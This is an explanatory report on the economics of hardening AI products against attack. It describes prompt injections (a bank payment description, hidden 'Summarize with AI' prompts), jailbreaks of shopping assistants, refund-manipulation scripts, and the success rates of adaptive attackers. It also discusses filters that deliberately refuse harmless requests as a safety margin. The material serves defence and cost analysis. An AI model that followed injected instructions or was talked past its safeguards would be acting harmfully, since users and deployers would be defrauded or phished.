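# How companies decide what adversarial robustness is worth in AI products: cost, user trust and regulation

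## What does a product team decide when it decides about adversarial robustness?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. Hardening is any work that raises it, whether on the model, the filters around it or the product's design. Hardening costs money and makes products a little less helpful to honest users, and no known method makes a system completely robust. Every company that sells a product built on AI therefore decides how much hardening to do, even if it never discusses the question.

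Suppose a retailer is about to launch a customer-service assistant that can read emails, look up orders and pay refunds. It runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Before launch, the product team has to decide what to protect against and how far to go. To answer the first question, security engineers write a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they can do and what they want. Here it would include a customer who wants a refund for a lamp that arrived intact, and a stranger who has never bought anything but emails in the hope that the assistant will act on the message. There is no standard document for deciding how far to go. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US standards agency NIST, deliberately makes no recommendation about how much risk to tolerate, because the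 right level depends so heavily on the application.

Robustness differs from ordinary reliability, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the assistant misreads one email in a thousand. If the errors fall at random, the retailer loses a few refunds a month and can budget for them. An attacker looks for the one email in a thousand, sends it again the next day and posts it on a forum. Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. A team that tests its assistant on last year's customer emails therefore learns how reliable it is but almost nothing about how robust it is, since hardly anyone writing last year was trying to fool an AI system. To test robustness, the team needs red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system on its owner's behalf.

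Adversarial robustness also differs from conventional software security. A thief could steal an employee's password even if the retailer had no AI. The conventional attack most like the new ones is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by passing the visitor's input through a channel that the database never treats as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because a language model has no such channel. It receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. A security team therefore can't eliminate the flaw as it can with SQL injection. It can only make attacks less likely to succeed and plan for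 those that do.

### Four kinds of attack, and who gets hurt

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the face-recognition service ID.me, which several US states used to check people claiming unemployment benefit, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures of somebody else, and public money was at risk. Similarly, a retailer that accepts a doctored photo of a broken lamp pays for the lamp. Real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords). The study examined 4,600 samples that the detector couldn't classify confidently and found 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The attackers mostly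 made simple edits to images, and none used the mathematical optimisation common in academic attacks.

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter to learn from its conversations. Users fed it abuse, it retrained on the abuse, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. These hurt the people who read them and damaged Microsoft's reputation. The retailer can avoid most of this risk by not training on what customers write, but its supplier's model learned from the open web, where attackers can also plant material.

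A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that researchers got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to list places to acquire dangerous chemicals. It also reports that Reddit users said they had talked Rufus out of its shopping role and used the expensive underlying model for free. The jailbreaker gets what they wanted in both cases, but the chemicals list could harm people outside the conversation, and Amazon pays for the free computing.

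Customers may try to argue a retailer's assistant into a refund that its rules forbid. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested 100 scripts of this kind across ten service settings on five models. The scripts worked about 56 percent of the time in airline support, 28 percent at a hotel front desk, and between 2 and 6 percent in a second-hand marketplace, a healthcare portal and a housing chatbot. Rates for individual models ran from 6.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.1) to 26.5 percent (DeepSeek v3.2), so the setting made more difference than the model. The test was small, with about ten scripts per setting. It scored only the first reply, and the assistant had no refund system behind it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 marked the replies and were also among the five models tested, all of which are now old. Still, a gap between 56 and 2 percent is hard to attribute to noise, which gives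 a team good reason to attack its own product in its own setting before trusting a general score.

In a prompt injection, an attacker can turn an AI assistant against its user by hiding instructions in something the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. Vissers and Van hamme tested this on Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers (*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, 2026). They sent €0.02 to an account and wrote instructions in the payment description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and could then show them a convincing phishing message. The customer would have lost the money if the phishing had worked, but the bank had to fix the flaw.

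Some attackers are legitimate companies. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports that Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies using more than 50 prompts hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told assistants to remember those companies as trusted sources, so users get advice that the companies have skewed.

Zhang and others also call a user's own attempts "direct" prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party, someone other than the user or the AI. The narrower definition is more useful to a company because it separates attacks that have different victims. Refund fraud costs the retailer money, so its finance department will pay to reduce it. Phishing through the assistant harms the customer, and the retailer loses money only through complaints, compensation, lawsuits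 or lost trade. Help with dangerous chemicals harms people who have nothing to do with the retailer. A team that counts only its own expected losses will put too much of its effort into preventing refund fraud.

### What the team can do, and what only its supplier can do

The company that builds a model (the developer) controls different things from the company that puts it into a product or service (the deployer). The retailer is a deployer.

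The developer trains the model to resist attacks, and the retailer chooses which model to buy. The developer can generate attacks during training and teach the model the right response to each, or teach it to give the company's instructions more weight than anything in a third party's text. Generating attacks is expensive, and Vassilev and colleagues note that training on them usually makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs.

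Either company can add a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. This adds compute overhead, the extra computing cost as a percentage of the cost of running the model alone. Attackers can fool the classifier too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Lists of forbidden phrases are a particularly weak kind of filter, as David C points out, because attackers can always rephrase an attack.

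The retailer decides what the assistant can do, and this is probably its best control. David C passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A stranger who emails the retailer has no right to issue refunds, so an assistant reading the stranger's email should have no refund tool. The team could split the work between two components. The first is a model that reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and a complaint. The second is ordinary code that never sees the email, checks the order against the rules and pays up to €50. An attacker who completely fools the model can only make it fill in the form wrongly, however easy it is to fool.

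An employee could approve each payment above €50. This works as long as the employee reads what they approve, and it reduces the saving that justified the assistant. Some companies leave approval to the user instead. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advised users of its browsing agent to check confirmation requests carefully, stay logged out of accounts where possible and give narrow instructions. This costs OpenAI little, but it leaves the final check to the person a prompt injection would harm.

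Both companies can monitor for attacks and respond. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts show up before a successful one. The retailer can see refund patterns and close accounts, while the developer can see attempts against many deployers and retrain the model.

The team can also delay or withhold the feature. For example, it can launch an assistant that answers questions and let it issue refunds later or not at all. David C thinks a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A developer who withholds a capability makes this choice for every deployer at once. The team can instead accept the risk, which is also what happens when nobody decides. Accepting it may well be sensible, and Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust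 Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, think it is for most applications.

Sometimes the same company develops a model and deploys it in a product. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells a browser extension built on them. It has measured attacks on the extension with the model alone, with its old safeguards and with improved ones, using an adaptive attacker, who knows about a defence and changes method to get round it. A deployer who buys the model to build a rival extension starts from the model-only figure and has to supply its own safeguards.

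### Missed attacks and false refusals

The usual measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. It means little without the number of tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from July for a benchmark of prompt injections. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts got through 2.0 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the 15-attempt figure was 20 percent. (Fifteen independent tries at 0.2 percent would succeed about 3 percent of the time, so some targets evidently stay shut however often the attacker knocks.)

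OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), but the best of these numbers are now very low. By summer 2026, Opus 5 had gone through 129 browser scenarios without one successful attack, as The Decoder reported. That result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2 percent, which is small for a shop but perhaps large for a bank.

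The team also has to account for false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or sends to a weaker model. A safeguard classifier scores each message by how much it looks like an attack, and someone chooses the score at which it starts blocking. Harmless messages can score high, such as a customer writing "ignore my last email, I want the money back instead", because they resemble attacks.

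The table shows how an imaginary filter would handle 1,000 messages to the retailer's assistant, 20 of them attacks, at three settings. It counts every attack the filter misses as a success, though in practice the model would refuse some of them.

| Filter setting | Attacks that succeed (of 20) | Attack success rate | Harmless messages blocked (of 980) | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
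| Loose | 10 | 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 4 | 20% | 15 | 1.5% |
| Strict | 1 | 5% | 78 | 8.0% |

Moving the filter from loose to medium stops six more attacks and turns away 13 more honest customers, about two for each extra attack stopped. Moving from medium to strict stops three more attacks and turns away 63 more honest customers, or 21 for each. At the strict setting, four out of five blocked messages come from honest customers. The ratio gets worse as attacks become rarer. With two attacks per thousand messages, the strict filter would refuse about 40 honest customers for every attack it stopped.

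Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better filter or design can reduce both. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a frontier, where only a system already on it must give up accuracy to gain robustness. Few products start there, so a team should first look for improvements that don't require a trade-off. The €50 limit comes close, since it turns away nobody with a small claim. The retailer can also run the filter strictly on messages that ask for money and loosely on those that ask where a parcel is, since a successful attack on the latter would reveal only a parcel's location.

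## What does hardening an AI product cost?

Hardening an AI product means building a better filter or design, running it on every message and continuing to test it. Computing expenses, slower responses and false refusals continue as long as the product runs. Spending on staff and outside testing and the delay to launch come mostly before the product earns anything. Anthropic has published figures for several of these burdens, on two generations of the same safeguard.

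### Two generations of one filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers safeguard targets one danger, a person using its Claude models to get detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps and a beginner can't check the model's answers, so the company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which would give reliable help with nearly all the steps.

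*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate many sample requests and answers, both harmful and harmless. Software then translates and rewords the samples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The team trains two filters on these samples. The input filter reads the user's message, and the output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, producing a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). If the score passes the cut-off, the answer stops there.

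The prototype was very hard to break but unusable as a product, because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The team then lengthened the list of permitted subjects, reset the cut-offs and built the filters from a smaller model. Before choosing the cut-offs, it decided to accept at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on ordinary multi-turn conversations, and five points on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Within those limits it picked the settings that caught the most jailbreaks.

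Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the results for the improved version, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons:

- Jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent with them. The test used 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Some targeted classifiers specifically, but the collection was fixed, so the figure doesn't describe someone who keeps adapting.
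- Compute overhead was 23.7 percent. This is an estimate, which the team made by applying the price of each token to a random sample of real Claude.ai requests.
- Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

Some users also see a larger rise in refusals than the average. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on harmless chemistry questions, so the filter would block a chemistry teacher more often than someone planning a holiday.

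A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a redesign. Each of the old filters judged only one side of the conversation, and testers had found ways to make each side look innocent on its own. The team fixed this and then worked on reducing the cost.

It first replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. Human attackers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate, but the safeguard cost 50 percent more to run.

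To reduce the cost, the team put a cheaper classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, roughly a tenth of the total. Its false alarms only trigger a check by the larger one, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computing cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

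The last change removed nearly all the computation needed for the first check. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and normally it discards them. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of those numbers, with learned weights, to score how harmful the exchange looks. The main model has already done most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, so averaging their scores is more accurate than using either alone.

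In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether those exchanges are blocked depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares the four designs. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Live traffic refused |
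|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, two filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing overhead is large and plausible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent if it ran on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the table, since 3.5 percent of the first generation's 23.7 percent overhead is 0.8 percent. If a supplier passed the overhead on in full, a retailer spending €10,000 a month on its model would have paid €2,370 a month for the first-generation safeguard and about €100 for the second.

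Refusals fell by about a third on live traffic, from 0.073 percent with the first-generation design in the table to 0.05 percent with the new one. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop because it starts from 0.38 percent, a figure that came from those 19 conversations. The new rate comes from a month of live traffic to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025. The two designs in the middle of the table refused slightly fewer requests than the final one, so Anthropic gave up a little helpfulness for a large saving. All of these rates include harmful requests that the filter rightly blocked, so the false refusal rates are lower.

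The newer designs are more robust than the first generation, but the final system's lead over the two middle designs may be due to chance. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the first generation's rate they would have found three or four serious weaknesses, but finding one instead of four can easily happen by chance. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 serious weaknesses in about a million queries, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the first generation's rate. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using substantial effort and automated tools.

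### Refusing harmless requests on purpose

The Constitutional Classifiers team tried to keep false refusals down, but Anthropic deliberately accepted more of them for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work and relied on safeguards to block the dangerous abilities in Fable 5.

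Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this approach, which the company calls a safety margin. The margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway, in case a dangerous one scores a little too low. It corresponds to the "strict" row for the retailer's imaginary filter. The margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes a request look somewhat safer than it is may get past the cut-off, but it usually gets the attacker only the mostly harmless help that falls within the margin. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks reported up to the end of June were of this minor kind.

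The safety margin burdens programmers and security staff most, because their ordinary work looks most like an attack. Anthropic reduced this burden by sending each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. A good answer from last month's model is much less annoying than no answer. A count of false refusals is therefore a poor measure of harm to users unless it comes with a record of what happened after each one.

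Fixing a single bypass can make a model refuse even more harmless requests. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, and a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its own tests had found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for the extra refusals, which makes the tradeoff hard for outsiders to judge.

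### Waiting for the check

Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it. If a filter has to approve the whole answer first, and the answer takes ten seconds to write, the user waits at least ten seconds to see the first words instead of, say, half a second. Sharma and colleagues treated this delay as unacceptable for a chat or coding product, so their output filter scores each token as it arrives and predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful.

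If a company shows an answer before the filter has finished checking it, the company can't take back what the user has already read. Bugs in the software around the filter can expose more text. One in the prototype let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, which at first made one tester's report look like a universal jailbreak.

An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as sending emails or running programs, has to wait for a safety check to finish before it acts, because an action such as a payment can't be stopped halfway. An agent may take dozens of actions in one task. *AgentBouncer* (2026) tests a tool that supervises coding agents by checking their requests to the computer's operating system. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, the tool called a language model 7.8 times per task on average. A task that took 60 seconds without supervision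 took 108 with it, and the cost rose by 38 percent, or about a third of a cent. AgentSentinel, a rival tool that called a model 63.7 times per task, raised the time by 356 percent and the cost by 364 percent. A third tool, which used only fixed rules, added very little time and no model costs.

Running times on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office and banking tasks with planted attacks, vary just as widely. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that agents took 1.2 times as long under a defence called Progent, 3.7 times under Tool-Guard and 7.3 times under DRIFT. The delay matters more when someone is waiting for the agent. A customer asking about a refund will notice an extra 48 seconds, but a developer who leaves an agent to fix bugs overnight won't.

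### Tasks the agent can no longer finish

Researchers have built general versions of the retailer's split between a model that reads emails and ordinary code that pays. In CaMeL, a widely studied version, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a step that would send data somewhere it shouldn't go. Instructions that a stranger plants in an email may change the second model's output, but they can't add a step to the program.

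The weakness is that many legitimate tasks depend on what the agent reads while doing them. If a user says "follow the supplier's instructions for returning this lamp", the first model has to plan the return without access to the instructions.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured the loss on AgentDojo. With no defence, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-max finished 66.3 percent of harmless tasks, and 21.2 percent of planted attacks succeeded. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 43.1 percent of the harmless tasks, and its average time on a subset of 200 tasks rose from 6.3 seconds to 81.7. The paper's own defence also stopped every attack, while the agent finished 64.3 percent of the tasks and took 10.3 seconds. This defence lets the main model read everything, but first turns the user's request into a list of permissions, such as "pay the recipient named in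 this bill, once". Software checks each action against the list, and a separate model reviews requests to extend it.

Both designs blocked every attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, but one reduced task completion by 23 percentage points and the other by 2. The comparison comes from the team that developed the second design and ran the tests of the first itself. On a harder benchmark, where attackers spread an attack over many steps, 29.4 percent of attacks got through ToolFence.

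How many tasks a defended agent can finish depends as much on the kind of task as on the defence's design. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called AgentDyn, whose tasks often force the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. An undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old OpenAI model, finished 46.7 percent of them. With the ROPE defence, which checks that each sensitive value (such as a payee) came from a source the user approved, it finished 36.7 percent. With three stricter defences it finished 18.3, 15.0 and 6.7 percent, and the lowest of these rates would make a product nearly useless.

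In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to systems in which several agents hand work to one another, and tested it with five models of differing ability. Attack success fell from 12.9 percent to zero. The systems completed fewer tasks with the defence, but this loss shrank as the models improved and was modest for the strongest.

The most recent figures come from *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to protect agents that operate a web browser. A website's operator labels each part of a page as trustworthy or untrustworthy and as public or private. The agent sees a placeholder instead of any untrustworthy text, and it can ask to see the text itself. If it does, the software requires the user's approval for any later action that the text might have influenced. No attack succeeded, even though the researchers assumed the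 worst possible attacker, one who dictates the model's output whenever the model reads planted text. The table gives the share of 56 harmless tasks that each model finished, averaged over all the tasks.

| Model | No defence | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

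Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it. Some tasks involved passwords or phishing messages, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped the undefended agent from continuing. SPIDES hid that material behind placeholders, so it triggered the filters less. Opus 5.5's low score without SPIDES is partly due to those filters. A company that combines several defences can't work out the total loss in performance by adding up the loss from each, and in this case the sum would have been too high.

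SPIDES roughly doubled the price of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42 depending on the model. It also asked the user for approval 1.84 times per completed task. The researchers assumed a user who can always tell a safe request from a dangerous one, but Li and colleagues point out that people accept the vast majority of permission prompts. The approvals therefore take up users' attention and probably add less safety than the test implies. Somebody also has to write the labels. A retailer can label its own pages, but a company selling a general browsing agent has to persuade everybody else to label theirs.

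### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In ordinary training, a program shows an image classifier a picture, measures its error and adjusts the model slightly. In adversarial training, the program first searches for small changes to the picture that would mislead the model most, adjusting the pixel values a little at a time, and then trains on the altered picture. Each round of searching takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training takes about four times as much computing with three rounds per picture and about eight times as much with seven.

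In Entrepreneur's *This Is the Hidden 'AI Tax' That Founders Need to Budget For*, a contributor summarises his own study of training costs, which ran on a single type of graphics chip. Adversarial training made an image classifier 4.07 times as expensive to train, so a $10,000 job would cost about $40,000. The article also reports that differential privacy, a method that limits what a model can reveal about individual records in its training data, reduced accuracy on images from 86.7 to 56.4 percent and increased the error of a model that predicts sales from tables of data by 31.2 percent. These losses don't show how adversarial training affects accuracy. A bank that wants a fraud model to withstand doctored applications would have to measure that on its own data.

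The loss of accuracy is clearer for language models. Li and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of training a model to ignore instructions inside the material it reads. An agent running on Meta's Llama 3.3 finished 59.8 percent of the harmless AgentDojo tasks before this training, 50.2 percent after StruQ and 48.1 percent after SecAlign. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15.5 percent to 3.4 percent with StruQ and 1.5 percent with SecAlign. A company pays for the training once per model but for a filter on every message, so training looks better the more traffic a product has. However, the drop of about ten percentage points in finished tasks lasts as long as the company uses the model.

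### People, outside testers and time

The prizes for outside testing are small. In the programme that tested the first prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The cost was low because the programme paid mainly for success and most attempts failed. When Anthropic put the improved system on the public web for a week in February 2025, the 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it. One found a universal jailbreak, and the company paid $55,000 in prizes. For the second generation, Anthropic raised the top prize from $15,000 to $35,000.

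Staff almost certainly cost far more than the prizes. The paper on the second generation has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, whose work included training the classifiers, running the prize programme, monitoring live traffic and making the software fast. Few of them will have worked on it full time, but even ten full-time engineers for half a year would cost many times as much as the prizes. That work brought the compute overhead down to 1 percent, but a developer recovers the money only if it has a lot of traffic. A retailer could not do the same for one assistant, so it buys the protection from its supplier and pays only to test its own tools and rules.

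Hardening also takes people away from other work. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers on its cyber safeguards by moving them from other teams, so some other project went slower. The work continues after launch. Anthropic has promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and to give US government testers early access to new models that matter for national security, with its own technical staff working alongside them. Both promises require paid staff, and early access adds a step before a model's release.

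For a smaller company, the delay may be the biggest cost. Suppose the retailer expects its assistant to save €30,000 a month in staff time. A two-month test, the length of Anthropic's first prize programme, would cost €60,000 in lost savings, on top of testers' fees. Launching the assistant without its refund tool would avoid most of that loss.

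## How much protection does hardening buy, and for how long?

Suppose testers attack the retailer's assistant thousands of times during the two-month test and succeed in 1 percent of attempts. That rate applies only to the attacks they used, the assistant's configuration at the time and the limit on the number of tries. The finance department can't rely on it to forecast how often attacks will succeed after launch, because real attackers will choose their own attacks and decide when to give up, and the retailer will probably change the configuration within weeks.

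### One percent, a hundred times

If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1 percent success rate per attempt has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100), and the odds reach one half after 69. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to have the same 63 percent chance. Cutting the success rate tenfold therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts, which is a much bigger obstacle for someone typing into a chat window than for someone running a script.

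Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan tried "very strong" prompt injections on a Claude model from November 2025. The chance of at least one success was 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been 38 percent after ten, close to the measured rate, but 99 percent after a hundred.

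The likely reason is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 2 percent of attempts for half of the possible goals and never succeeds for the other half. The average success rate is still 1 percent. But a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen goal would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent if every goal had a 1 percent success rate. Another thousand attempts would add less than seven percentage points.

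Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who reads each refusal can work out what caused it, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. The retailer can also use failed attempts to identify attackers. If it closes an account after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1 percent success rate per attempt has only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding before having to open another account.

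That rule does nothing against an attacker who tries once on each of many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If all thousand people use the same assistant, an email that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. The retailer could see nothing for months and then have hundreds of compromised customers in one morning, and its average success rate would not show this risk.

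### Attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed list of known attacks, so a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar attacks, even if the model handles new attacks no better. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that published defences often failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. Anthropic cites their paper as a warning against fixed tests.

Anthropic therefore also tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks on earlier Claude models in a set of scenarios, then makes 200 attempts against the new model in each one. For browser agents, Anthropic uses attacks that its testers developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and allows ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. "Computer use" means the agent works through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The safeguards are probes that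 check what the agent reads and, for the browser, a classifier that also checks each action before the agent takes it.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no injection safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
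| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The scenario-count columns are more useful to a company whose attackers can keep trying. With safeguards on, about 2 percent of the first Shade attacker's attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in nearly half of the coding scenarios.

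The two coding rows use the same model, scenarios and number of attempts, but Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The change was even larger for Claude Opus 5, where the attack success rate rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent without safeguards and from 0.39 to 18.21 percent with them. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which was a fair description of how it did against that month's attacks. Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but clearly less robust against the second.

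Anthropic regards the stronger attacker, Shade, as a stress test because it practised on the scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt, so 57 percent isn't a forecast either. The real figure for a product in use probably lies between the score on a fixed list of attacks and the score against a well-practised attacker, and for coding agents that range is very wide.

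Safeguards can become outdated, just as models can. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, new safeguards cut the attack success rate by about half, from 23.6 to 11.2 percent, according to Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*. Anthropic later tested four models against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The earlier safeguards removed only 5 to 22 percent of successful attacks, depending on the model, while improved safeguards lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. The two tests also differed in ways other than date, so ageing may not fully explain why the earlier safeguards did worse in the second test, but a company still relying on them would have had much less protection than it thought.

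Public benchmarks need renewing for the same reason. Gray Swan builds its prompt injection benchmark from competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe these in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing institutes. In one competition, 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). They had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded at least some of the time against every model. Gray Swan then keeps the attacks that work on many models.

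In July, attackers got past Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time on this benchmark, and The Decoder reported 2.8 percent for Fable 5. Those scores were out of date by September, when the same models scored 4.8 and 6.5 percent on the version in Anthropic's card. Part of the increase comes from changes to the test, which gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also ran it for the first time with the classifiers that send some requests to an older model.

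Suppliers differ by more than that. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent within 15 attempts on the September version, the best rival (Gemini 3.7 Flash) scored 9.2 percent, and most others scored between 24 and 53 percent. A buyer also doesn't need the most expensive model. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

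Comparing suppliers using their own documents is harder. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent, some with several attempt limits. OpenAI published one score, for known attacks on its connectors (links to outside services), and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A deployer that wants to know how often attacks succeed within a hundred attempts may have to run the test itself.

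### The same model, set up differently

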